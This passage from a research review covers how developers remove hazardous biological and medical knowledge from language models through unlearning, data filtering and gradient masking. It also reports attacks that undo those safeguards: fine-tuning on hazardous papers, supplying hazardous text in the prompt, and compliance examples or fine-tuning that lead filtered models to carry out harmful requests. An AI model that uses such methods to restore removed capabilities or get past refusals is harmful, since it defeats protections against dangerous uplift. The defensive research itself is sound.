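Whole topics make poor targets for a similar reason. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but removing the whole curriculum would remove far too much. Even a well-chosen target can be what makes a model useful. People build models that suggest molecules for new drugs partly so that drug discovery requires less expertise, and those who fear chemical weapons worry that making them will require less expertise too.

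Bogen and colleagues therefore advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They call this mistake the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Ed Felten. A toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but it can do little except make toast, while a machine flexible enough to be widely useful can also be misused. The comparison with computers is imperfect, because a PC will run any program that someone supplies, whereas a language model's abilities depend heavily on what it learned in training, over which developers have some control.

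Under retrain equivalence, successful unlearning can by definition involve some loss, because the model must lose every ability it owed to the forgotten data. A method that protects such an ability may be valuable, but Yoon and colleagues would call it suppression, editing or alignment rather than unlearning. They also accept that a retrained model may give plausible but false answers if the deleted data contained the evidence for the true ones.

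The definition does not determine how large these losses are, but the theorems help show when they are unavoidable. Suppose the deleted data include the plant's only records of deliberate contamination. Like the new operator who had never seen anyone intervene, a correctly unlearned model then cannot guarantee a regret below about 0.12 once someone starts contaminating every batch. The same is true of a model whose developer filtered out the records before training.

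### Shared storage and shared information

Unlearning can also do damage because a network's representations of two subjects overlap. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), standard methods work well on isolated targets, such as biographies of fictitious authors, but in dual-use subjects they alter representations that harmless neighboring tasks also use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes current unlearning methods as effective at making models safer, but with the loss of some positive uses.

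Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, prove a limit of this kind for models that generate images from text. They treat each concept as a region of the model's internal activity, and define κ as the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Suppose that after unlearning, no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε. The average change in the internal activity for other concepts, γ, is then at least

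γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L measures how sharply the probability of producing a concept can respond to a change in internal activity. If κ is zero, the bound allows a developer to erase the target without any damage. Wang and colleagues estimated κ at 0.89 for dogs, whose region overlaps with those for puppies and labradors, and at 0.27 for castles.

The proof assumes that erasing horses means moving every point in the horse region, including points that prompts about donkeys produce. It therefore limits what a developer can do to a network in which the two concepts already overlap, but it doesn't show that they must overlap in every network. The overlap varies with design. In the image model SDXL, the prompt encoder placed nine of ten concepts in overlapping regions, while the prompt encoder in FLUX, another image model, showed no measurable overlap for any of the five concepts tested. Erasing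 a concept in FLUX still damaged neighboring concepts, so overlap can also arise in later stages of a model.

Another limit applies to methods that use only the trained model and the data to be forgotten. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers several training sets that share the data to be deleted and lead to nearly the same model. Retraining on the remaining data would give a clearly different model for each set. Without that remaining data, a method cannot determine which retrained model to match, so it must fail to match at least some of them. A developer who has kept the full training data can avoid this problem by retraining.

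Better engineering might also reduce the damage from overlapping representations. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, locate the parts of a network that support a capability, then change them while disturbing other functions as little as possible. They report that this unlearns more selectively than methods that alter the weights broadly. Nayebi proves that when an agent's tests fall into separate blocks, good performance favors informational modularity, which roughly means keeping the information for different blocks apart.

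The argument from the theorems would still hold after all these improvements, because it concerns what knowledge a task requires, not where a network stores that knowledge. Even if a model kept its knowledge of the effect of contamination in a separate module that a developer could remove cleanly, it would still need that module after a leak. The argument is therefore more general than the results about overlap, but it also depends more on what the useful task requires.

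### Which variables the useful task depends on

The theorems cover only variables that causally affect the utility the developer wants to preserve. A doctor's success with patients does not depend on how an attacker might obtain a pathogen or hide a laboratory, so the theorems don't rule out deleting that knowledge without making the doctor's AI less robust. Since an attack needs all of its steps to work, deleting the knowledge for steps that no useful task shares might prevent it, even if the attacker can learn everything else from the model.

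Some dangerous knowledge is about upstream causes, though. A virus's genes influence how easily it spreads, which influences what happens to patients. If the genes are among the variables, a doctor who is robust to interventions on them must know what mutations do, and someone could use that knowledge to make a virus worse. Whether people need this knowledge depends on what information they get about a change. A doctor who hears that a new strain spreads twice as fast can prepare without knowing which mutation is responsible. A scientist who has only the strain's genetic sequence needs to know what mutations do to decide whether to raise the alarm. Developers may therefore be able to remove this knowledge from a medical assistant but not from an early-warning system.

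The choice of variables matters because the same world can be described in more or less detail. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two lists of variables for human health: a detailed one that includes sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, and a broader one that includes dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. An observer could question the same person or language model about interventions on either list and recover a different causal model from each. Being robust to changes in the broad variables does not require being robust to changes in the detailed ones.

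Richens and Everitt require the list to include every common cause of the variables on it. If the list includes how fast a virus spreads and how severe the disease is, it must also include whatever influences both. That common cause could be listed as the virus's strain, without a separate variable for each position in its genome. An AI that knows how each existing strain behaves can be robust to a change of strain without knowing how to design a new one.

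### Which shifts the model must handle

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the agent copes with every local intervention and every mixture of them, but real users ask for much less. If the contamination rate at the plant never exceeds 10%, then the risk of instability never exceeds 17%, so running is always the better choice. The model then needs only the information that the risk stays below 30%. A developer could delete all of the model's knowledge about contamination without raising its regret.

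Even perfect performance under a wide range of shifts can leave important facts undetermined. Suppose the model makes the best decision at every contamination rate from 0% to 100%, but never has to handle any other kind of intervention. It runs batches when the rate is below 2/7 and shuts down when it is above. From this, an observer learns only that the risk is exactly 30% at a rate of 2/7:

(2/7) × P(Y=1 | X=1) + (5/7) × P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.3

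The true values, 0.8 and 0.1, satisfy this equation, but so do 0.5 and 0.22, or 1 and 0.02. The chance that a contaminated batch is unstable could therefore be anything from just above 30% to 100%. To determine it, the observer would need to see the model's decisions under interventions on instability itself, such as stabilizing some of the batches.

The LessWrong post argues that, in general, the more interventions a theorem of this kind requires an agent to handle, the less realistic the agent becomes. This is a serious weakness in the argument against removal, but it does not make robust models safe. The saboteur doesn't need to know the exact probability, only that contamination makes batches less stable, and can learn this from the model shutting down at high rates.

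### How much regret people will accept

The more regret users accept, the less knowledge a model needs to count as robust. If users accept a regret of 1/7 at the plant, the model can ignore contamination entirely. If they accept only 0.05, and the model must handle every local intervention, its estimate of the chance that a contaminated batch is unstable has to fall between about 0.69 and 0.96. Anyone who claims that removing knowledge reduces robustness therefore needs to specify how much regret is too much.

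Users who care about average performance can tolerate more ignorance still. If the pipe contaminates every batch on one day in 200, and the plant is otherwise normal, a model that always runs has an average regret of

0.5 / 200 = 0.0025

By this measure, the deletion does almost no harm. But people often want robust models for rare events. A hospital that buys an AI to help with outbreaks will judge it by how it performs during one, even if outbreaks account for a tiny share of its use, so the average would be a poor measure of what the hospital had lost.

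### Information that is hard to extract

A model can contain the information for a harmful task even if that information is hard to use. Theorem 3 takes the causal model as given and does not address how hard it is to obtain.

At the plant, an observer can find the rate at which the model switches from running to shutting down with few questions. Each question can halve the range of possible values, so ten narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. But the number of probabilities can grow very quickly with the number of causes. A variable with 20 yes-or-no causes can have a different probability for each of more than a million combinations (2²⁰). Recovering them all this way could take longer than learning the same facts by experiment.

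Google DeepMind's plan for AI safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), sets the standard that restoring a removed capability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. A model might meet this standard even if its decisions carried all the information in a causal model, as long as that information was hard enough to extract and use. In that case, the theorems would not show that the model was dangerous.

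This reply works better for specialized models than for general assistants. If a model can pursue any goal that a user describes in words, the user can ask for the harmful policy directly instead of reconstructing the model's causal model from thousands of decisions. Refusal training may block the request, but it only suppresses the knowledge.

### Models that are not robust to begin with

The argument also does not apply directly to a model that does not meet the theorems' conditions, and Richens and Everitt do not claim that existing language models meet them. In 2024, they noted that such models had the best scores on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about whether the models reasoned causally or had found some other way to pass. They also discuss AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures accurately but, according to one study they cite, has not improved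 understanding of the underlying biochemistry. A system can be very useful under familiar conditions without the causal knowledge it would need under unfamiliar ones.

A developer may be able to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that was never robust without making it less robust. But this would not show that the same removal is harmless in a robust model, since the original model may have handled the relevant shifts badly even with the knowledge. A fair test would start with a model that handles those shifts well and compare its regret before and after the removal. Developers are trying to make models more dependable in new situations, and the more they succeed, the more of the theorems' conditions their models will meet.

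### The limit that remains

These replies refute the claim that removing dangerous knowledge must always reduce robustness. A narrower limit still follows from Deeb and Roger's standard for full removal, under which the weights contain no information about the deleted fact. This limit does not require an agent that can handle every local intervention.

Imagine two possible worlds that differ in that fact. If the weights carry no information about it and the input does not supply it, the model must make the same choices, with the same probabilities, in both. Now suppose the useful task calls for one decision in the first world and another in the second. Let Δ₁ be the extra cost of the wrong decision in the first world, and Δ₂ the extra cost in the second. Whatever the model does, its regret in at least one of the worlds is no less than

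Δ₁Δ₂ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂)

For example, suppose contaminated batches are unstable 80% of the time in the first world and 10% of the time in the second. When the pipe contaminates every batch, running has an expected loss 0.5 higher than shutting down in the first world, and 0.2 lower in the second. The formula gives 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7. This limit applies to retraining, filtering and unlearning if they remove the fact completely.

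A developer might try to get around it by making the model shut down by default after every leak. If contamination is dangerous, the model's regret would be zero. But if the developer chose this default because contamination is dangerous, the choice has put information about the danger back into the weights. A default chosen without regard to the danger would be wrong in a world where contamination is harmless.

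The limit matters only if the model must handle conditions in which the fact changes the best decision, and if the resulting regret is more than people will accept. It also doesn't apply when the input supplies the fact. For example, a hospital could keep hazardous virology out of a model's weights and provide the relevant documents when an authorized doctor asks about an outbreak. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that dual-use knowledge calls for access controls that depend on context. But someone must know which documents the model will need, and that is hardest to predict in the unfamiliar conditions for which people want a robust model.

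## The view that dangerous knowledge can be left out of training

People who expect removal to do little harm to a model's general abilities base this on the training data rather than on a theory of agents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that hazardous scientific knowledge is precise and that models learn it from only a small subset of their training documents. A model can learn that anthrax is deadly from thousands of news stories, but few documents contain the exact steps and quantities of a laboratory protocol. General abilities, such as following a story or reasoning about everyday objects, draw on far more of the data. If developers leave out the few hazardous documents, a model should lack the hazardous knowledge but keep its general abilities. In the terms of the theorems, most useful tasks do not depend on the variables those documents describe.

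A weaker version of the view is that the knowledge only needs to be hard to regain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) accept that people can still teach an open-weight model a missing subject by fine-tuning it, and they aim to make this harder while preserving useful abilities. Google DeepMind's standard, that restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it, is also of this kind. The limit that follows from zero information does not directly apply to this weaker version.

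### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested the view on the biology questions in WMDP. The benchmark's makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the same hazardous subjects, including the papers behind the questions. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The resulting blocklist had 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "phage library". About 92% of the pretraining documents passed the blocklist check, a simple text search that takes almost no compute.

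The team trained the second-stage classifier on about 198,000 examples of hazardous papers, other biology and general text. It is meant to keep harmless documents, such as advice to cover one's cough, that the blocklist flags because they mention pathogens. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter uses the classifier only in the final phase, where it removes 4.96% of documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

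The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models trained on some documents twice to reach the same total.

Measuring the result was difficult because models can use shortcuts to answer WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those. They also made a version that hides the options. The model assigns each answer a probability separately, and the most probable one counts as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

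| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, and about ten points better than guessing when they were shown, either because the wording still gave hints or because the models could work out some answers from the biology they had kept. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain their lower scores, because when the team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples, both improved by about two points and the gap remained.

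Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain in general ability comes from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. Without that test, the three averages are 59.0%, 58.3% and 59.2%. Differences this small are consistent with no loss, at least on these tests.

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the hazardous papers, including the sources of the test questions. They report that the filtered models resisted this training, and that filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best defenses that developers add after training. One of those defenses, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, as RMU does. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

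O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect good training text to be the scarcer resource. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they guess that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands. The papers came from PubMed, a public database, so much of that expense would be in working out which ones to choose. An attacker who has the hazardous text can also avoid retraining by putting a passage in the prompt, where the filtered models could use it.

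The team also tested whether teaching models false information would work better than leaving the hazardous knowledge out. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts, then mixed the altered versions into the final phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

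### Filtering single tokens

A filter that removes whole documents misses medical passages in pages about other things and discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that about 77% of the educational web pages in their training data had at least one medical token, and that only half of the tokens in documents a classifier labeled medical were medical.

To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They found 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if at least two of these were unusually active on it. The label could then spread to neighboring tokens, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to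 train a small classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security.

The experiments tested two ways of filtering the labeled tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a blank placeholder, so the model never reads them.

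Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how far filtering set them back:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

For the largest model, removal caused a slowdown of about 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. This means the model trained with removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. An attacker would not necessarily need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge.

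The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or in the humanities. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine among those the models were supposed to keep. But in a comparison of models with 521 million parameters, it reduced biology performance less than document filtering that caused the same loss in medicine.

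A filtered model does not detect the gaps in its knowledge. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking answered that the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media. A developer would want such a model to decline medical questions, but it might seem that a model has to know a subject to recognize questions about it.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions hardly more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. They propose that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. That distinction gives a developer only coarse control over what the model refuses.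 Small token-filtered models were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who had filtered out both would struggle to make a model refuse questions about only one.

Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start, so filtering only the last phase would achieve much less.

### Giving the knowledge its own weights

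Filtering fails when the labels are wrong. Shilov and colleagues' routing method, selective gradient masking, is meant to tolerate such errors by keeping the dangerous subject in reserved weights that the developer later sets to zero. A gradient lists, for each weight, the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss. The table shows what happens in each training step, where θ_forget stands for the reserved weights and θ_retain for the rest.

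| Label | While the network predicts | While the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | All weights are active | Gradients for θ_retain become zero, so only θ_forget changes |
| Harmless | θ_forget is switched off | Only θ_retain changes |
| Uncertain | All weights are active | All weights may change |

In Shilov and colleagues' main experiment, the reserved weights, θ_forget, covered one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 other internal units in each block of the network. What the model learns from unlabeled dangerous text mostly ends up in these weights too. Once labeled examples have taught them something about the subject, they contribute much of the model's ability to predict it, so further text on the subject changes them most. The researchers saw this when they measured gradients in a small model without any masking.

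They also measured how much gets past. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

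0.965 / 144 ≈ 0.7%

By the same definition, a filter leaks 100% of the text it misses. Leakage fell steadily as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared masking with a weak filter that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strict filter. However, training with masking needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance as a model with no filter.

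One training run yields two models, because the knowledge stays in place until the developer deletes it. A hospital that needs medical knowledge in an outbreak could have the complete model, while the public gets the one with the knowledge deleted. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) instead uses the same method to make networks whose subjects overlap less.

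Shilov and colleagues did not test the method on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the method to these models. Hazardous text changes only the router and a chosen group of experts, which the developer can then remove. The router cannot send ordinary text to that group. But the original experts already hold hazardous knowledge, which has to fade as they train on ordinary text. The parts that all tokens share stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge in them would remain. This version therefore gives less assurance than masking from the start.

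### Training against the subject

Filtering doesn't control how a model behaves on the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi use some of the discarded text to make the model perform badly on that subject. Like Rathi and Radford, they chose medicine as the subject to remove.

1. A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until 20% of all tokens are gone.
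2. The model trains normally on what is left.
3. After every 50 normal steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, those that make up the top 5% of tokens. This step raises the loss and is several times larger than a normal one.

The 50 normal steps that follow can repair the damage that gradient ascent does to the model's other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi tried six more elaborate objectives, and none gave a better trade-off. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

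The table below shows the results reported for models with about one billion parameters. The first three columns give the increase in loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to bring the model's loss on PubMed articles down to the unfiltered model's. RMU was applied to a model whose training documents had already been filtered.

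| Method | Medicine | Biology | General | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression steps | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

With the suppression steps, regaining the knowledge took about 20 times as much training as with filtering alone. The steps added about a third to the loss on biology that filtering had already caused, but still harmed biology less than token filtering or RMU did. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, they roughly doubled filtering's effect on biology and only tripled the training needed to regain medical knowledge.

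One of their side experiments shows that a larger rise in loss does not necessarily mean more knowledge has been removed. An optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, keeps a running record of past gradients. When normal training and suppression shared one record, the smallest model's loss on medical text rose by about 11, compared with 0.5 when the records were separate. With the shared record, loss on biology also rose by more than 25. Nearly all of the extra loss on medical text vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

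### Why the estimates of durability differ

Filtering withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in one experiment but failed after 0.10 million in another. Shilov and colleagues' results fall between these. Undoing their weak filter took 85 million tokens of biology, undoing either their strict filter or masking took 92 million, and undoing RMU took 13 million.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
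|---|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Hazardous biology | Biology | Medicine |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 254 million | 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 3.7 billion | About 21 billion |
| Measure | Accuracy on questions | Loss on Wikipedia articles | Loss on PubMed articles |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 305 million, the end of the test | 85 to 92 million to catch up | 0.10 million to catch up |

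The difference in size explains little, since even as a share of pretraining, the first figure is about a hundred times the last. The difference in measures matters more. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting when a filtered model predicts PubMed articles as well as the unfiltered model did before any fine-tuning. But the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it had little practice with journal articles itself. Fine-tuning teaches the filtered model the headings, abbreviations and stock phrases of such articles, which lowers its average loss even if it learns no medicine. The filtered model had probably caught up in style well before it recovered the missing knowledge, because 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, and the filter had removed around four billion.

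Their results support this reading. Suppression was nine times as durable as token filtering on the PubMed measure. On medical questions, though, the token-filtered model matched the suppressed one by the end of the longest attack.

In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, style could not help in the same way, because the models had trained on Wikipedia and were also tested on it. The unfiltered model had seen about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). A filtered model needs 85 to 92 million to catch up, or roughly two thirds as many, which is close to learning the subject from scratch.

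The attacks also differed in strength. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate, the size of each fine-tuning step, that restored performance fastest. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002. Rathi and Radford searched for the fastest rate for their own models and found values 15 to 50 times higher than that. Larger models often need lower rates, so these values may not carry over, but a better-tuned attack might have broken O'Brien and colleagues' filter sooner.

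It is therefore safer to compare token counts within one experiment than across experiments. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU in Rathi and Radford's largest models, and about seven times as much in Shilov and colleagues' models. Both results favor filtering, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. To estimate the danger from an open-weight model, one would want to test it on hazardous questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did, after an attack as carefully tuned as Glarou and Jaggi's.

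### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked less well for toxic language. Two teams that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. They speculated that a model has to understand bad behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this holds for propensities, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, but not for knowledge. A model cannot recite a protocol it has never seen, but a propensity requires no precise information, so a model can still be abusive using ordinary words that no filter would remove.

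To test the idea, they attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one with harmful text and one without. A language model scored each one from 0 to 1 on how fully and competently it carried out harmful requests.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| After fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.55 | 0.56 |

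The filtered model seemed perfectly safe until someone attacked it, and then it was no safer than the other model, or less safe. Rathi and Radford's account of refusal training fits this result. A model that has never trained on medical terms can treat them as a signal to refuse, but insults don't give a model filtered for toxicity the same signal, because it has trained on all their words in other settings.

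The distinction is still a hypothesis. The experiments on each side used different models, filters and attacks, and the ones about knowledge covered only biology, medicine and a language. Some dangerous abilities may also belong partly to both categories. Finding flaws in software, for example, depends partly on specific facts about known attacks and partly on general programming skill, which a developer would want to keep. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related problem with their filter. It removes text about a subject, but the text that most improves a dangerous ability may not appear to be about that subject.

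### Small models, stand-in subjects and familiar conditions

Critics can object that these experiments used small models and stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and did not test the models under distribution shift. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and most had far fewer than two billion.

Some trends suggest that removal gets easier as models get larger. As model size increased, the slowdown from filtering grew in Rathi and Radford's experiments, leakage fell in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, and the advantage of suppression over filtering alone rose from 3 times to 20 times in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments.

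But a larger slowdown does not mean more resistance to fine-tuning. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, while the models and their pretraining data grew ninefold. Larger models learn more from each example, which helps attackers and makes each document that a filter misses more dangerous. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models would need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through. These trends do not establish what would happen in the largest models.

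The stand-in subjects could make removing dangerous knowledge look either harder or easier than it is. Medicine is much broader than the know-how for a weapon, so removing it probably does more damage to neighboring subjects. Hazardous text is likely to be rarer than biology text, which makes up about 4% of Wikipedia. That gives a model less to learn from, but it also gives a developer fewer examples for training a filter. Answering multiple-choice questions or predicting medical text is also very different from helping someone carry out an attack.

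The lack of tests under distribution shift matters most for the dispute about robustness. O'Brien and colleagues' four general tests cover exam questions, common sense about physical objects, predicting the last words of passages and choosing plausible continuations of everyday scenes. The filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on these familiar kinds of question, but the tests could not detect a loss like the one at the chemical plant, which appeared only after a leak. Their unfiltered model also scored only 45% on the exam questions, where guessing scores 25%, so it would have been a poor starting point for a test of robustness.

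The experiments therefore support the claim that a model can do most familiar tasks without training on the hazardous documents. They do not show that a filtered model would handle a new disease as well as an unfiltered one. The losses in biology are a reason to doubt that it would, since responding to an outbreak is likely to require knowledge of subjects close to the ones removed.

Rathi and Radford suggest dealing with such losses by giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. Because filtering has most of its effect early in training, they expect that a developer could train the missing material back in at a reasonable cost, while an attacker would still find it expensive. The hospital would then have its robust model, but the public's model could still fail in an outbreak.

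## How much useful ability is lost with the dangerous kind

Whether a developer can remove dangerous knowledge without losing much useful ability depends first on how separable the two kinds of knowledge are. Researchers usually measure this with two scores, one for what a model should forget and one for what it should keep. A drop in the first score with no change in the second suggests that a method has separated them, but the second score is usually an average over familiar questions, so it may miss the losses that the theorems predict in unfamiliar conditions.

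### Reading a WMDP score

Researchers compare a model's accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions before and after unlearning. To measure what ability it keeps, they usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. In both tests, each question has four options labeled A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability.

Li and colleagues reported the results below in 2024. They applied CUT, an early version of RMU, to Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. CUT used a direction computed from the difference between the model's internal activity on prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", whereas RMU uses a random direction.

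| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3% | 64.6% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 22.9% |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% |

Guessing scores 25%, so it helps to ask what share of its advantage over guessing the model lost:

share lost = (before − after) / (before − 25)

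The model lost 89% of its advantage over guessing on hazardous biology (36.2 / 40.5) and about 4% on MMLU as a whole (1.5 / 33.5). By these two measures, CUT separated the two kinds of knowledge well. However, the model lost its whole advantage in virology, where the questions are introductory and it was supposed to keep the ability to answer them. Its college biology score hardly changed. CUT therefore separated virology from the rest of biology but did not separate hazardous virology from harmless virology.

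The MMLU average barely reflects the drop in virology because virology is only one of its 57 subjects. If all the subjects had equal weight, a 29.5-point drop in one would lower the average by only about half a point.

The choice of retain text probably contributed to the damage. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers to use as retain text, but CUT worked better with Wikipedia articles, because the model relearned some of the hazardous material from text too similar to the forget set. Training on Wikipedia therefore did little to protect the model's knowledge of the biology closest to the hazards. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn hazardous chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

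Yi-34B, a larger model with 34 billion parameters, did no better. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 46% in computer security and from 67% to 52% in college computer science.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found a similar pattern for RMU itself. They applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in perplexity, which is one divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to each correct token. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on hazardous text and about 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields. It did not rise on general Wikipedia text, so a developer who checked only general text would have found no damage.

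They also measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to each weight. RMU changed this sensitivity by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% for general text. The 6.0% figure had a margin of error of 1.2 points, so it is hard to tell apart from the 7.1%. A variant called Adaptive RMU changed the sensitivity slightly more for the harmless text from the same fields than for the hazardous text. These patterns varied between models, so a result from one model does not establish how selective a method is.

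### Some subjects have closer neighbors

The damage also depends on what a developer removes. Li and colleagues used CUT to make Zephyr-7B forget three ordinary subjects from MMLU, and tested it on a neighboring subject each time. Accuracy on each forgotten subject fell to about chance or below.

| Forgotten | Neighbor | Neighbor before | Neighbor after | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
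| Physics | Mathematics | 34.6% | 33.5% | 11% |
| Economics | Econometrics | 45.6% | 36.8% | 43% |
| Law | Jurisprudence | 71.3% | 32.4% | 84% |

Jurisprudence is so close to law that it is debatable whether removing a model's knowledge of law should leave its knowledge of jurisprudence intact. The mathematics result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model scored barely above chance even before the removal.

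The wording and style of the text to be forgotten may matter too. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that models unlearn text faster when it resembles their other training data, but that this severely harms their usefulness. Unusual text takes more gradient ascent but gives better results. This supports the view that a developer can remove precise laboratory protocols with little loss of useful ability, provided that they look different enough from ordinary science.

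### Invented authors and real books

Two other benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, come from research on privacy and copyright. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The model should still remember what it knows about the other invented authors, real authors and the world.

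When the authors are invented, researchers need little compute to fine-tune a second model without the forgotten ones and use it as a reference. Building such a reference for WMDP would mean repeating all of pretraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes such retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models, which is why most evaluations rely on indirect measures.

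*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes TOFU's two standard scores. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the reference model, with 1 being the best possible score. Model utility combines performance on the three kinds of knowledge the model should keep.

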